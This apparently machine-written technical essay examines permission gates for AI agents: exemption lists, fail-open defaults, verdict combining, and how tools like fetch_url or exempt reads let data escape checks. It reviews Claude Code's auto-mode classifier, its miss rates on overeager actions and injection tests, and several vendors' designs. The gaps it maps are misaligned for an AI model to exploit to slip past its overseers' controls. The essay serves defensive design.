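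Settings, like missing arguments, can weaken a loop without warning. Netresearch's *ADR-113* (2026), from six days earlier, describes a switch for the policy's data-sensitivity check. The check enforced its decisions only if the setting was exactly `enforce`. With `ENFORCE`, an empty value or an unreadable file, it reported its decisions but still offered the tool. The developers reversed the rule so that only an explicit `observe` turns off enforcement, though they left `observe` as the shipped default for the time being.

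jess, which refuses unmarked tools when it has no approver, handles a missing component better than nr-llm used to. A programmer who wants a gate that permits everything has to call a function named `AllowAll`, which a reviewer can search for. Documentation is a poor substitute for either approach. mast's notes on its permission package went on claiming that none of the package's checks protected anything after a new version had put some of them to use, and the developers corrected the notes only during a later review.

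### Tools that arrive at run time

A test that runs when the code changes can examine only the tools that the code contains. MCP servers supply theirs when the agent connects, and may change them afterwards. A build-time test passes without ever having seen these tools, so the program needs to make the same assertion at start-up and again whenever a server's list changes:

```
for each t in E:
    if t is not in R, or has no label,
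       or is outside the guarded class, or is in the dangerous class:
        remove t from E for this session, and log the reason
```

Removing the entry puts the tool back behind the gate, and the agent can keep running. But if a built-in tool fails the assertion, the developers shipped a bad list, and the program should probably refuse to start.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes a general form of this step, in which a privileged part of the system classifies each new tool and decides which checks apply before the agent can use it. A company that connects its agent to three known servers can have somebody label their tools in advance, but an agent that connects to whatever server its user installs needs another source for the labels.

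The program could ask a language model for the label. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a program between the agent and its servers that does this whenever it discovers a tool. The model uses the tool's name, description and input format to label the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and whether the tool has external effects. If the answer is invalid, the request fails or the model's confidence is low, the program fails closed by asking the user. A confident wrong answer does not trigger this prompt. The tool's description may also be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines tools whose code does not match their descriptions, and advises that client programs not trust a tool's description or other metadata by default.

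Annotations are not a reliable source of labels either. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found them on only 325 of 1,856 tools. Trofimov and Novikov caution that even when an annotation has a value, that is little evidence that anyone chose it. In their data, 65.8% of tools set the hint for destructive behavior, but the hint has no meaning on a tool that is also marked read-only, and only 12.9% of tools had a value that applied.

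Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes a run-time policy that an administrator can set to refuse calls to any tool without a read-only annotation. The rule counts a missing value as false. This is stricter than default deny, which would only send the call to the gate.

### Static verification of a gate's rules

An invariant test takes the gate and the later checks as given and asks which tools they cover. Static verification examines the rules of those checks without running them. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, apply it to a gate that a program compiles from a company's written policy. A language model reads the policy and proposes rules, each consisting of a condition and the tools it governs. An ordinary program then compares every proposed rule with the tools' published names and arguments. The main comparisons are set operations much like E ⊆ G:

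- A rule must not block the tools that satisfy its own condition. "Authenticate the user first" became a rule that covered all tools, including the two that look the user up, so nobody could ever have authenticated. The program removes those two from the rule, for the same reason that a plan requirement has to exempt `record_plan`.
- A rule that demands the user's confirmation may cover only tools that change something. One such rule had covered eight tools that merely looked things up or calculated, and the program exempted them.
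- A rule that depends on an argument may cover only tools that accept that argument.
- If a condition needs a tool to satisfy it, at least one such tool must exist.

Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Their checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 retail rules. They then processed a second set of proposals with the checks turned off, and 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. With every check on, all the rules could function.

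A larger, more capable model also proposed defective rules. One of its airline rules required authentication in a system that had no way to authenticate, so it would have refused every call to all 14 tools. The gate repeats most of the checks when it loads the file, and it discarded the rule then. These load-time checks are the static counterpart of a start-up assertion and take milliseconds.

The checks show only that each rule, taken alone, is free of the faults on their list. Two rules can pass separately and still deadlock if each blocks the tool that satisfies the other. The checks also don't compare a rule with the meaning of the policy. For example, a telecoms policy required the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every static check because, like the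 mislabelled `fetch_url`, it was consistent with everything the program compared it with. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

Where it can, the compiler uses rules that block a call until some fact is present, rather than rules that block a call while some fact is present. If the fact is missing, the first kind blocks the call and the second lets it through. Similarly, if an exempt tool hasn't been assigned to any class, a test that every exempt tool is in the guarded class fails, but a test that no exempt tool is in a prohibited class passes.

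The comparison of arguments is the most useful part to borrow for an exemption list because it tests whether a check can work on the tools it covers. Yu and colleagues saw the effect of omitting it in tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in an agent's data. In the benchmark's workplace-messaging tasks, a rule about recipients covered several tools that have no `recipient` argument, so it never took effect for them. Attacks succeeded through an executed call in 15 of 105 runs. After the compiler switched those tools to a broader condition that read the arguments they do have, none succeeded, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

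If a developer had wrongly recorded those messaging tools as guarded, an inclusion test would still have passed. The same comparison would catch the third edit to the eight-tool list, because the rule for local reads examines an argument called `path` and `fetch_url` accepts only a `url`. A test that compared the argument names would fail however `fetch_url` was labelled.

Yu and colleagues measured the share of the agent's changes to bookings and orders that broke the policy. With the compiled gate, it fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. If one confirmation from the user can cover several announced changes, the starting figures drop to 36.8% and 13.6%. The airline agent also made far fewer changes under the gate, 116 instead of 353. These results cover the gate as a whole, so they don't show how much the static checks contributed.

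Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of rules that they wrote by hand, so that the rules being tested were not also used to measure the results. But both sets refused every change to a basic-economy flight booking, although the policy allows some cabin upgrades, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake. Separate records are still better than one, but people can misread the same policy in the same way. Outsiders can inspect the published rules but cannot rerun the compiler, which is proprietary.

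Nobody appears to have published how often invariant tests catch bad exemptions. The django-moo documentation describes the project's tests but doesn't count the mistakes they have stopped. *NOMOS* reports defect rates for rules that a language model wrote from a long document, but a programmer's one-line additions to a list may go wrong less often or in different ways. A project with a few years of test records could count the failures that led someone to withdraw an exemption. Its developers could also add bad entries deliberately and count how many the tests catch, though this would cover only the mistakes they thought to include.

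### Wrong labels and combined calls

A passing test means that the exemption list agrees with the labels, so its value depends on how good the labels are, and people find tools hard to label consistently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers with the help of AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools he rated, he gave 75 the same class as the draft, 67 a stricter one and 6 a looser one. Waghmare and Sufi also translated the servers' own annotations into the five classes, and the results differed from the draft for 118 of 481 tools.

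Waghmare and Sufi rightly refuse to call either figure an error rate, since nobody knows the correct answers. The sample also included every tool from the two smallest classes, so it is weak evidence about the average tool. Many disagreements were about what a label should cover, such as whether an outsider might see a change before someone reverses it. Others were oversights, such as a suggested rating that put `browser_find` in the most harmless class despite an option that names an output file.

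Experiments can test whether a label is true. Waghmare and Sufi ran six real tools on test data, tried to undo the effects and compared the state before and after. Their draft had classed `git_commit` as fully reversible, but the documented way of undoing it did not restore everything when a merge was in progress. Each experiment takes far more work than a set comparison, and its result holds only for the conditions tested. Labels made for one agent also may not suit another. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) classified 69 tools by hand and describes the classification as specific to one deployment's catalog.

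Even if every label is correct, the inclusion and disjointness tests don't cover the combined effects of calls, because they check one tool at a time. `read_file` and `record_plan` are each harmless enough to exempt. But if `record_plan` always saves to a folder that the whole company can open, an agent can read a private file and quote it in a plan, exposing it to everyone in the company without either call going through the gate. A later check that judges each call separately might also pass both.

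Catching such cases requires a check that remembers earlier calls. Waghmare and Sufi built one that moves any call able to send data outside into the strictest class once the session has read something, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded agent runs in which an attack had succeeded, and could identify the harmful action in 29 of them. The check would have asked for approval in all 29, while a rule that only distinguished reads from writes would have asked in 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the check would have added nine approval requests to 1,895. All 11 extra cases depended on recognizing that a web request can carry data out. When web requests were treated as ordinary reads, the check would have asked for approval in only 18 of the 29 runs.

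## What still checks an exempt call

In one program, a call to a tool on the exemption list skips the gate but still goes through the later checks. In another, being on the list counts as approval, and the call runs at once. Suppose the eight-tool agent has a rule against reading a folder of payroll files, and `read_file` is on the list. The rule blocks a request for a payroll file in the first program, but it never runs in the second, so the agent reads the file. Claude Code's auto mode works like the second program, sending calls to its exempt tools directly to execution.

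GitLab's *Agent tool governance* documents a beta feature in which a separate layer checks each tool call even after a project has admitted the agent. The rules depend on the user's role and on whether the action is a read, write or delete. These action types are as coarse as MCP's read-only hint, so a rule based on them alone would presumably treat `fetch_url` like `read_file`.

### Combining verdicts

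A check can return one of three verdicts on a call: allow it, ask a person, or deny it. When several checks run on the same call, the simplest safe rule is to take the strictest verdict, so deny overrides ask and ask overrides allow.

```
checks = later_checks
if not exempt:
    checks = [gate] + later_checks

verdict = allow
for each check in checks:
    try:
        v = check(t, call.arguments)
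    on any error:
        v = deny
    verdict = strictest(verdict, v)
```

Under this rule, the order of the checks does not affect the result, and adding a check can only make it stricter. An "allow" from one check does not guarantee that the call will run, because any other check can overrule it. An exemption therefore removes one check and leaves the others unchanged.

The rule is too rigid for everyday use, though. Someone who writes a rule allowing `git status` wants to stop being asked about it, but if the default verdict is "ask", their rule has no effect. core-agent, whose gate mast reuses, solves this by checking deny rules first, then allow rules, then the current mode. A deny rule overrides everything else, and an allow rule overrides only the mode's default. The outcome of the rules is "not the final say", according to the code comments, because core-agent also runs other checks,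 such as whether a file is in a permitted folder.

Other programs check a list of rules in order and stop at the first match, so the order determines the result. For example, if a broad rule allows `write_file` anywhere in a project, and a narrow rule added later in the list for one task denies it in the `migrations` folder, the program allows the write because it never reaches the narrow rule.

| Request | Broad rule first | Narrow rule first |
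|---|---|---|
| write `notes.txt` | runs | runs |
| write `migrations/0042.sql` | runs | refused |

If the broad rule comes first, the program never reaches the narrow one. Most requests give the same result in either order, so the mistake can go unnoticed until the agent changes a file in `migrations`.

### Agentao's six steps

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a program for running agents that combines the two methods. Its decision function takes the tool, the arguments, the state of the session and the policy, and returns allow, prompt or deny. The published pseudocode has six steps:

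1. Deny the call if a fixed safety check finds it unsafe.
2. Deny it if the session is in read-only mode and the tool is not marked read-only.
3. Deny it if it matches a deny rule for this particular run.
4. Go through the rules of the host application and return the verdict of the first match.
5. Do the same with the rules of the current permission mode.
6. If nothing has matched, prompt if the tool has a flag requiring confirmation, and otherwise allow.

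The first three steps can only deny, so no allow rule can override them and their order doesn't affect the verdict. Step 3 prevents broader allow rules from overriding task-specific restrictions, as Jin and colleagues want. The ban on changing `migrations` would belong in that step.

From step 4 on, an "allow" approves the call and ends the procedure. If a host rule allows file writes, the program never checks the mode's rules or the tool's own flag. This could cause trouble in Agentao's plan mode, in which the agent is supposed to think without side effects and cannot write files. The pseudocode gives only read-only mode its own step, so plan mode's ban would come at step 5, too late to stop a write the host has allowed. The software may handle plan mode elsewhere. If it doesn't, the developers could move the ban up to the steps that can only deny.

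Step 6 is harder to reconcile with the paper's claim that ambiguous cases fail closed, because a call runs if no rule mentions the tool and its developer forgot the confirmation flag. Under default deny, the gate would prompt for confirmation unless someone had marked the tool as not needing it.

Agentao also lets plugins attach hooks that run before a tool. A hook can deny a call, turn an "allow" into a prompt or add restrictions, but Jin and colleagues describe no way for it to loosen a verdict, so installing one should never widen an exemption. Jin and colleagues report no measurements of how well the design works in practice.

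### How much a later check makes up for

Some invented rates can show what an exemption costs when a later check remains. Suppose the gate misses 5% of harmful calls and the later check misses 10%. A harmful call to a gated tool runs only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(gate misses) × P(later check misses, given that the gate missed)

If their errors are independent, the second factor is 10%, and together they miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of harmful calls. If the later check misses every harmful call the gate misses, the second factor is 100%, and together they miss 5%. Only the later check applies to an exempt call, and it misses 10% of harmful calls.

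| Harmful calls that run | Independent errors | Gate's misses all within the later check's | No later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated tool | 0.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Exempt tool | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Exempting a tool therefore makes a harmful call to it twenty times as likely to run in the first case, but only twice as likely in the second. The increase is smaller in the second case because the gate tends to miss the same harmful calls as the later check, so skipping it removes less protection.

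The effect on the whole agent depends on what share of its harmful calls use exempt tools. If 5% do, and the errors are independent, the share of all harmful calls that run nearly doubles, from 0.5% to 0.975%. A well-chosen list should raise it less, because harmless tools account for few harmful calls.

Independent checks are hard to design. Two classifiers built on the same language model will probably misread some of the same commands. A fixed rule about file paths and a person reading the request are more likely to err on different calls. A check can also depend on the model it judges. In one of Agentao's illustrative cases, the agent may send a reply to a customer only if the call's `confidence` argument is at least 0.9. The model supplies that argument, so the check is weakest when the model is confidently wrong.

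The 10% is also an average, but the safety of an exemption depends on the later check's miss rate on the exempt tools. The path rule would have a 100% miss rate on the mislabelled `fetch_url`.

### mast's plan requirement and the checks behind it

mast runs agents that diagnose and repair computing clusters, and its optional plan requirement is a good example of an exemption that means "no objection". The requirement is the gate here, and a table called `planExemptTools` is the exemption list. Until the agent has recorded a plan, the gate refuses any tool that isn't in the table, even in `yolo`, the most permissive mode. Once the agent records a plan, the requirement is satisfied for the rest of the session, unless the operator rejects the plan and makes the agent write another.

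mast applies further checks to calls that the workload (the job an operator has configured) classes as mutating, meaning that they change something. The deny rules come first. Next comes plan mode, which is separate from the plan requirement despite its name and stops every tool from running. If neither refuses the call, a person has to approve it. The function that makes this decision in mast can return only a refusal or a demand for approval, never plain permission. Permissive modes, allow rules and approvals from earlier in the session don't change that.

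`scale_deployment` changes how many copies of a service are running. If a developer wrongly adds it to `planExemptTools`, the agent can request that change before it has a plan. The user loses only the plan, because the deny rules still apply and a person still has to agree to the change.

mast's *approval* (2026) documents how the person answers. They can approve the call, reject it or edit its arguments. After an edit, mast checks the new arguments against the tool's input format and the deny rules, since the earlier verdict was about a different call. An ordinary approval covers one call only. If the user interface returns a broader one, such as permission for every call to the tool, mast refuses it instead of narrowing it, so that a badly designed interface fails visibly.

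There is one exception. When an agent proposes several changes together, the person can approve the whole set with a single answer. mast then lets the remaining calls run without asking again, under these conditions:

- The tool and arguments match the approved call exactly.
- The approval has not expired. By default it lasts ten minutes.
- No deny rule matches.
- Where the workload specifies a condition to check, such as the number of copies now running, the answer has not changed since the approval.

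mast offers this option only if its question showed every argument in full, because a person can't approve what they haven't seen. Such an approval is a far narrower exemption than an entry in `planExemptTools`, which covers every call to a tool and has no expiry date.

The order of mast's components also matters. After a restart, mast may replay a call that has already run, so it checks whether its record of completed calls can answer the call before sending it to the write gate, which requests approval. If the order were reversed, mast might ask an operator to approve a change that had already happened, and the operator might approve making it twice.

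### Why `fetch_url` lost its exemption

core-agent's plan requirement used to exempt `fetch_url`. The tool seems a natural candidate, since an agent often needs to look things up before it can plan, and fetching a page modifies nothing. But the request leaves the network. core-agent's developers dealt with the problem on 27 July 2026, and neither project now exempts the tool.

The read-only tools for skills, which are packaged sets of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task, kept their exemption. mast's documentation refers readers to the source file `gate.go` for the reason. A plausible reason is that loading instructions already installed with the agent is a local read, which sends nothing out and may help the agent write its plan.

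Removing `fetch_url` from the exemption list may achieve less in mast than in core-agent. core-agent's gate examines every tool call, but mast applies the plan requirement only to calls that the workload classes as mutating. If a workload classed `fetch_url` as non-mutating, which would be literally correct, removing it from the list would change nothing. The classification is in effect a second exemption list, and a more dangerous one than `planExemptTools`, because calls to a tool classed as non-mutating also skip the deny rules and the person's approval.

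Neither the permissions documentation nor the approval documentation mentions an invariant test on `planExemptTools`, though the developers may have written one without documenting it. The developers do describe tests of other assumptions. For instance, mast checks an agent's report when the agent calls `finish_task`, a tool from an outside library. A test confirms the tool's name on a live agent. If the library's developers rename the tool, the test fails, so the check doesn't stop working unnoticed.

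### When the later check is missing, fails or has nobody to ask

Programs differ in how they treat a missing check, and Agent Control Plane's *Trust Gate* documents two approaches in one product. If the operator has not created the policy by which agents earn trust, the program fails closed and no agent may execute anything. If a resource has no trust requirements, however, the program skips the trust check for it. That is reasonable if the operator decided the resource needed no protection, but the settings look the same if the operator forgot to set any requirements.

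The terminal agent deepseek-tui checks the domain of each `fetch_url` request against a network policy, but, as with nr-llm's optional components, only if the program has attached one. Without a policy, this check lets the request through. A code comment gives ad hoc tests as an example of this case and says that the behavior matches earlier versions.

core-agent has a similar weakness with a better fallback. If a programmer supplies no rules or folder limits, the gate treats both as empty and permissive. But the mode defaults to `ask`, so a person still has to approve calls that nothing else settles.

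Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, had a policy check that failed open. If mast can't interpret an operator's answer, it treats the answer as an error. This includes an answer that approves a call in one field and refuses it in another. If mast can't work out which condition to recheck before a call in an approved set, it doesn't approve that call in advance and asks about it separately.

Failing closed is especially important for exempt tools. If a later check fails open, the gate may still catch the problem in a gated call, but an exempt call may have no other check left.

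core-agent refuses a call that needs approval if it has no way to ask a person. An early version of its command-line program couldn't prompt the user, so the default `ask` mode refused every call that needed approval. A program can avoid this by checking at start-up that it can reach somebody.

core-agent and mast attach a separate gate to each user's session so that prompts reach that user. One program can serve several users' sessions, and its tools all exist before any user connects. If those tools kept using the gate they had at start-up, their prompts would go to a channel that no user was watching, and each call would wait forever.

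mast's write gate can wait a long time for an answer because it saves the question in the session's log, where it survives a restart. A program with nowhere to save it has to treat the demand for approval as a refusal. In Jin and colleagues' example of an unattended job, the host decides beforehand which tools the agent may use. If the agent then can't finish because the policy denies an operation, the run reports a failure so that the scheduler can alert someone.

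### Exemptions that outlive their checks

mast's corrected notes, from August 2026, also name checks that nothing calls. The list of forbidden shell commands and the check that keeps file tools inside permitted folders are "compiled and tested but unreached", because mast has no built-in shell or file tools.

This does no harm now, but it could if a developer added `read_file` to mast and exempted it, expecting the folder check to apply to every read. The agent could then read any file the operating system allows. The check exists, is documented and passes its tests, and if someone had labelled the tool as guarded on that basis, the inclusion test would pass too. Only a test that sends a forbidden path through the production loop would reveal the problem.

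Users can also remove a later check without realizing it. In an older version of core-agent, from which mast took its gate, the user can trust a tool for the rest of the session. Trusting `read_file` also turns off the folder check, so the agent can then read outside the permitted folders without a prompt. The developers chose this to spare users a long series of prompts, but someone who only wants fewer prompts may not expect to lift the limit on where the agent can read.

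In mast, the `on_mutation` setting can remove a check from every mutating tool. It normally requires approval, but `dry_run` makes mast report changes without carrying them out, and `apply` carries them out without asking anyone. The documentation is inconsistent about what protection remains under `apply`. It says that configured deny rules still hold, but also that the component that applies them is unused unless `on_mutation` requires approval. If the second statement is right, `apply` removes the deny rules and the plan requirement as well as human approval.

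These changes don't appear in the exemption list, so a reviewer who checks only the list will miss them. A bad entry on the list exposes only one tool, but losing the later check exposes every exempt tool that relied on it. With the invented rates, the share of those tools' harmful calls that get executed rises from 10% to 100%.

A project can make these dependencies visible by recording which later check justifies each exemption. For the eight-tool agent, the record and its test might look like this:

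```python
RELIES_ON = {
    "read_file":   "path rule",
    "search_text": "path rule",
    "record_plan": "plan location rule",
}

def test_reliance():
    active = {c.name for c in build_production_loop().later_checks}
    assert set(RELIES_ON) == EXEMPT
    assert set(RELIES_ON.values()) <= active
```

If someone removes the path rule from the production loop, the test fails, and the record shows that two exemptions depended on that rule. The developer then has to restore the rule, find another check for those tools or put them back behind the gate. The test also fails if someone exempts a tool without naming a check.

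The test can't show that the loop calls an installed check, or that users haven't switched the check off during a session. Logs from real use can help with both. Agentao records a permission decision before each tool starts, so that the host can reconstruct why a call ran. If the record also named every check that had returned a verdict, an engineer could search for `read_file` calls that ran without a verdict from the path rule.

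## Published designs of released agents

Developers can test their own agent's production loop, but people who use another company's agent usually have to learn from its documentation which tools are exempt, what happens to unlisted tools, and which checks still apply to exempt calls. Anthropic, Docker, GitLab, Microsoft and Mistral all publish such documentation, and Anthropic also reports how often its gate makes mistakes.

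### The three tiers of Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a model-based classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a research preview, and auto mode became available to all users on 10 July. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode unless the user or their organization has chosen another mode.

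The classifier is the gate in this design. The engineering post that Anthropic published in March sorts calls into three tiers:

1. **Listed tools.** A fixed list exempts tools that cannot modify state, such as file reads, text and file-name searches, code navigation, the to-do list and switches into and out of planning mode. Calls that match a user's own allow rules also skip the classifier.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can write and edit files in the project folder without a classifier call, because the user can review the changes through version control.
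3. **Everything else.** The classifier judges shell commands, web fetches, tools from outside suppliers, new subagents and file operations outside the project.

Any unlisted tool therefore goes to the classifier, which makes the list default-deny. Of the eight tools in the earlier example, this design would always gate `fetch_url`, `run_shell`, `send_email` and `spawn_agent`, and would gate `write_file` only outside the project folder.

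Exempting edits is the boldest of these choices because edits change state. It relies on a person checking the result afterwards, but version control can restore only committed work. If the agent overwrites uncommitted changes, the user may have no copy to go back to.

A call to a listed tool runs as soon as it has passed the user's hooks and deny rules, which come first according to Anthropic's Agent SDK documentation. The probe that screens tool results still scans what the call returns. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning but still passes the result along. The warning can make the agent's next call safer, but it comes too late to affect the read.

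The classifier does not see the results of tool calls either, so text in a hostile file cannot influence it directly. Anthropic also leaves file reads and searches out of the requests that Claude Code itself sends. The classifier therefore has to judge an upload from the command and the user's messages, without a record of what the agent has just read. Waghmare and Sufi's check, by contrast, became stricter about outgoing calls once a session had read something.

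### Why auto mode drops some of the user's rules

Users write allow rules to avoid permission prompts, but in auto mode those rules would also let calls skip the classifier. When Claude Code enters auto mode, it therefore suspends rules that allow every shell command, every use of an interpreter such as Python, or any script run through a package manager. Anthropic explains that otherwise "the commands most capable of causing damage" would never reach the classifier. The user's settings file does not change, and the rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

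Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands by June. It says 5% allow any command and another 43% have interpreter rules that allow nearly as much. It doesn't make clear whether those two figures are shares of all users or of users with a rule, so the proportion with a very broad rule could be about 48% or about 24%, either of which is large enough to weaken the gate substantially.

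Claude Code drops rules that are on a list of known dangers, and Anthropic acknowledges that any such list will be incomplete. Until version 2.1.236, the list omitted Monitor, a tool that runs its commands through the shell, so any rule allowing Monitor stayed in force and let its commands run without review. Claude Code now drops those rules, along with rules that allow the agent to start subagents.

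Narrow rules, such as one allowing `npm test`, remain in force. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still allow a destructive argument that the rule's author did not foresee. A setting called `classifyAllShell` suspends every allow rule for shell commands while auto mode is on. This applies default deny to the user's rules, but even commands the user has already judged harmless must then wait for the classifier.

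### Changes since the March post

Anthropic's current documentation adds several details and exceptions to the three tiers:

- Writes to protected paths go to the classifier even inside the project, and even if an allow rule matches. These paths include the `.git` folder, shell start-up files and Claude Code's own settings, where an edit could change what runs later or what the agent may do.
- The first time the agent reads a file outside its working folders, Claude Code asks the user. Their answer can permit such reads from then on or block them in every later session. Unattended runs skip the question, and the reads go ahead.
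- In a feature called Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls. The classifier reviews the program once and does not review the calls inside it. Deny rules still apply to those calls, though Anthropic warns that they do not match every form of shell command.
- If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the call.

The first two changes narrow the exemptions, while Code Mode creates a new one. Code Mode resembles mast's approval of several changes at once, but mast shows a person every argument in full. A Code Mode program may compute some of its arguments only as it runs, after the review.

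The classifier's default model has also changed, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the error rates in the March post describe an older version of the gate.

### How often the classifier errs

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, the second stage looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on three samples:

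| Sample | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic's staff | harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but also clears some dangerous calls that the first had caught. A needless block does little harm in this design, because the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

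The 17% is the most informative figure but the least precise, because it corresponds to about nine misses in 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so it is probably an average over several runs. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

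In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to correct this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise turn prompts off, and says the mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

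These rates describe the classifier and don't account for calls that never reach it. Suppose one dangerous action in ten is a listed read or an edit inside the project, and nothing else stops it. Auto mode would then let through that tenth and 17% of the rest, or about 25% of all dangerous actions, even if the classifier performed no worse. Anthropic has not published the real share. The post also doesn't specify whether the 10,000 staff calls included exempt ones. If they did, the reported rate of needless blocks would be lower than the rate for calls the classifier judges.

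Anthropic's August post, which announced auto mode as the default on several plans, gives newer results. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and auto mode blocked 937 of those commands, or 89%. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project and its surroundings, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic never had access to part of the test set, so the improvement did not come only from learning the examples. None of these percentages replaces the 17%, because a clearly dangerous command is easier to catch than a helpful agent going slightly too far.

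Trajectory Labs ran another test of 72 scenarios with planted instructions on three Claude models, ten times each. No attack succeeded with auto mode on. But with permission checks off, fewer than one in a thousand attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

The August post also compares whole sessions, which should include any harm done through exempt calls. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is the closest thing to field evidence, and the gap is encouraging. But it doesn't establish that auto mode caused the gap, because users chose their own mode, possibly according to the task, and the flagging could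 have worked differently in the two groups.

### Four other designs

Docker's *Permissions* describes the rules of the company's program for running agents. GitLab's beta feature governs the agents in its software development platform. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* covers Azure SRE Agent, which helps engineers keep cloud services running. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* covers Vibe, a coding agent with a classifier mode called smart approve.

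| Agent and mode | What is exempt | What happens to an unlisted tool | Checks an exempt call still meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | listed tools, most edits inside the project, narrow user rules | the classifier judges it | hooks and deny rules; a probe scans the result |
| Docker, `balanced` | calls labelled safe, allow rules | the user decides | mandatory hooks and deny rules |
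| Docker, `restricted` | calls labelled safe, allow rules | refused | mandatory hooks and deny rules |
| GitLab | reads, tools set to Always Allow | unclear (see below) | none named |
| Azure SRE Agent | allow rules | runs, unless it is marked as needing approval | hooks and global deny rules |
| Mistral Vibe, smart approve | allowlisted commands and paths, tools set to `always` | the classifier judges it | path and `.env` checks, except on allowlisted paths |

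Docker's program labels each call safe, destructive or unknown, and the mode determines how it handles each kind. In `strict` mode it asks about every call, in `balanced` it runs safe calls and asks about the others, and in `autonomous` it runs them all. In `restricted` mode, meant for unattended runs, it allows safe calls and refuses all others without asking, much like go-steer's `allow` mode.

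How strict `restricted` is depends on how tools are annotated. A call counts as safe if it is a shell command on a built-in list or if the tool is annotated as read-only. An external read such as `fetch_url`, correctly annotated, would therefore run in `restricted`. Claude Code is more cautious, since it sends web fetches and calls to third-party tools to the classifier.

Docker's allow rules also take precedence over the mode, so a user can approve a destructive command even in `restricted` mode. The sample configuration "Safe Shell Agent" allows every command that begins with `find`, which mast restricts because it can delete files. Docker describes `restricted` as "not a security boundary" and recommends a sandbox to anyone who needs real isolation.

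In Docker's program, mandatory hooks run on every call, but ordinary hooks run only when the mode's verdict is to ask the user. A check in an ordinary hook therefore never runs on a call exempted as safe, just as a check in Anthropic's `canUseTool` never runs on a pre-approved call.

Azure SRE Agent checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, so a user's allow rule overrides an administrator's ask rule. For example, an administrator may require approval for `kubectl apply`, a command that changes a computing cluster. Any user can add an allow rule for that command in their own conversation, and the command then runs immediately, even in Review mode, where the agent would normally pause. Microsoft intends this to let users skip approval for tools they have already checked. An administrator who needs a restriction that users cannot lift must write a deny rule. A hook that returns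 "allow" overrides even a deny rule, but only administrators can create hooks, and the program logs every such override.

In GitLab, a project's rule can be as strict as its group's rule or stricter, but never looser. This is the opposite of Azure SRE Agent, where local rules can only add permissions.

In Azure SRE Agent's Autonomous mode, a call that matches an "ask" rule runs without anyone's approval. A tool that matches no rule and isn't marked as needing approval runs in either mode, so a forgotten tool is exempt, as it would be with a list of gated tools.

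In Mistral Vibe, a tool set to `always` normally runs without approval, but Vibe still asks before the tool goes outside the working folder or touches an `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords. If the user puts a path on the tool's allowlist, Vibe skips both checks. A user who lists a path only because it lies outside the working folder may not expect to lose the check on `.env` files too. Separate exemptions for the two checks would avoid this.

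Mistral Vibe's Smart approve mode applies the user's rules before its classifier, so allowlisted commands run without the classifier checking them. Claude Code drops broad rules when it enters its similar mode, but Mistral does not mention Vibe doing this. If the classifier can't decide, Vibe asks the user, or denies the call if the run is unattended.

Mistral and Anthropic both warn that customizing these lists can remove the defaults. In Vibe, a user's own allowlist or denylist replaces the default one. Replacing the allowlist usually fails closed, because commands missing from the new list lose their exemption, but replacing the denylist fails open, because its built-in prohibitions disappear. In Claude Code, a user's classifier rules also replace the defaults unless the user includes the entry `$defaults`. Anthropic notes that omitting it from the list of blocked actions removes every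 built-in rule in that list, including the one against production deployments.

### Documented and actual behavior

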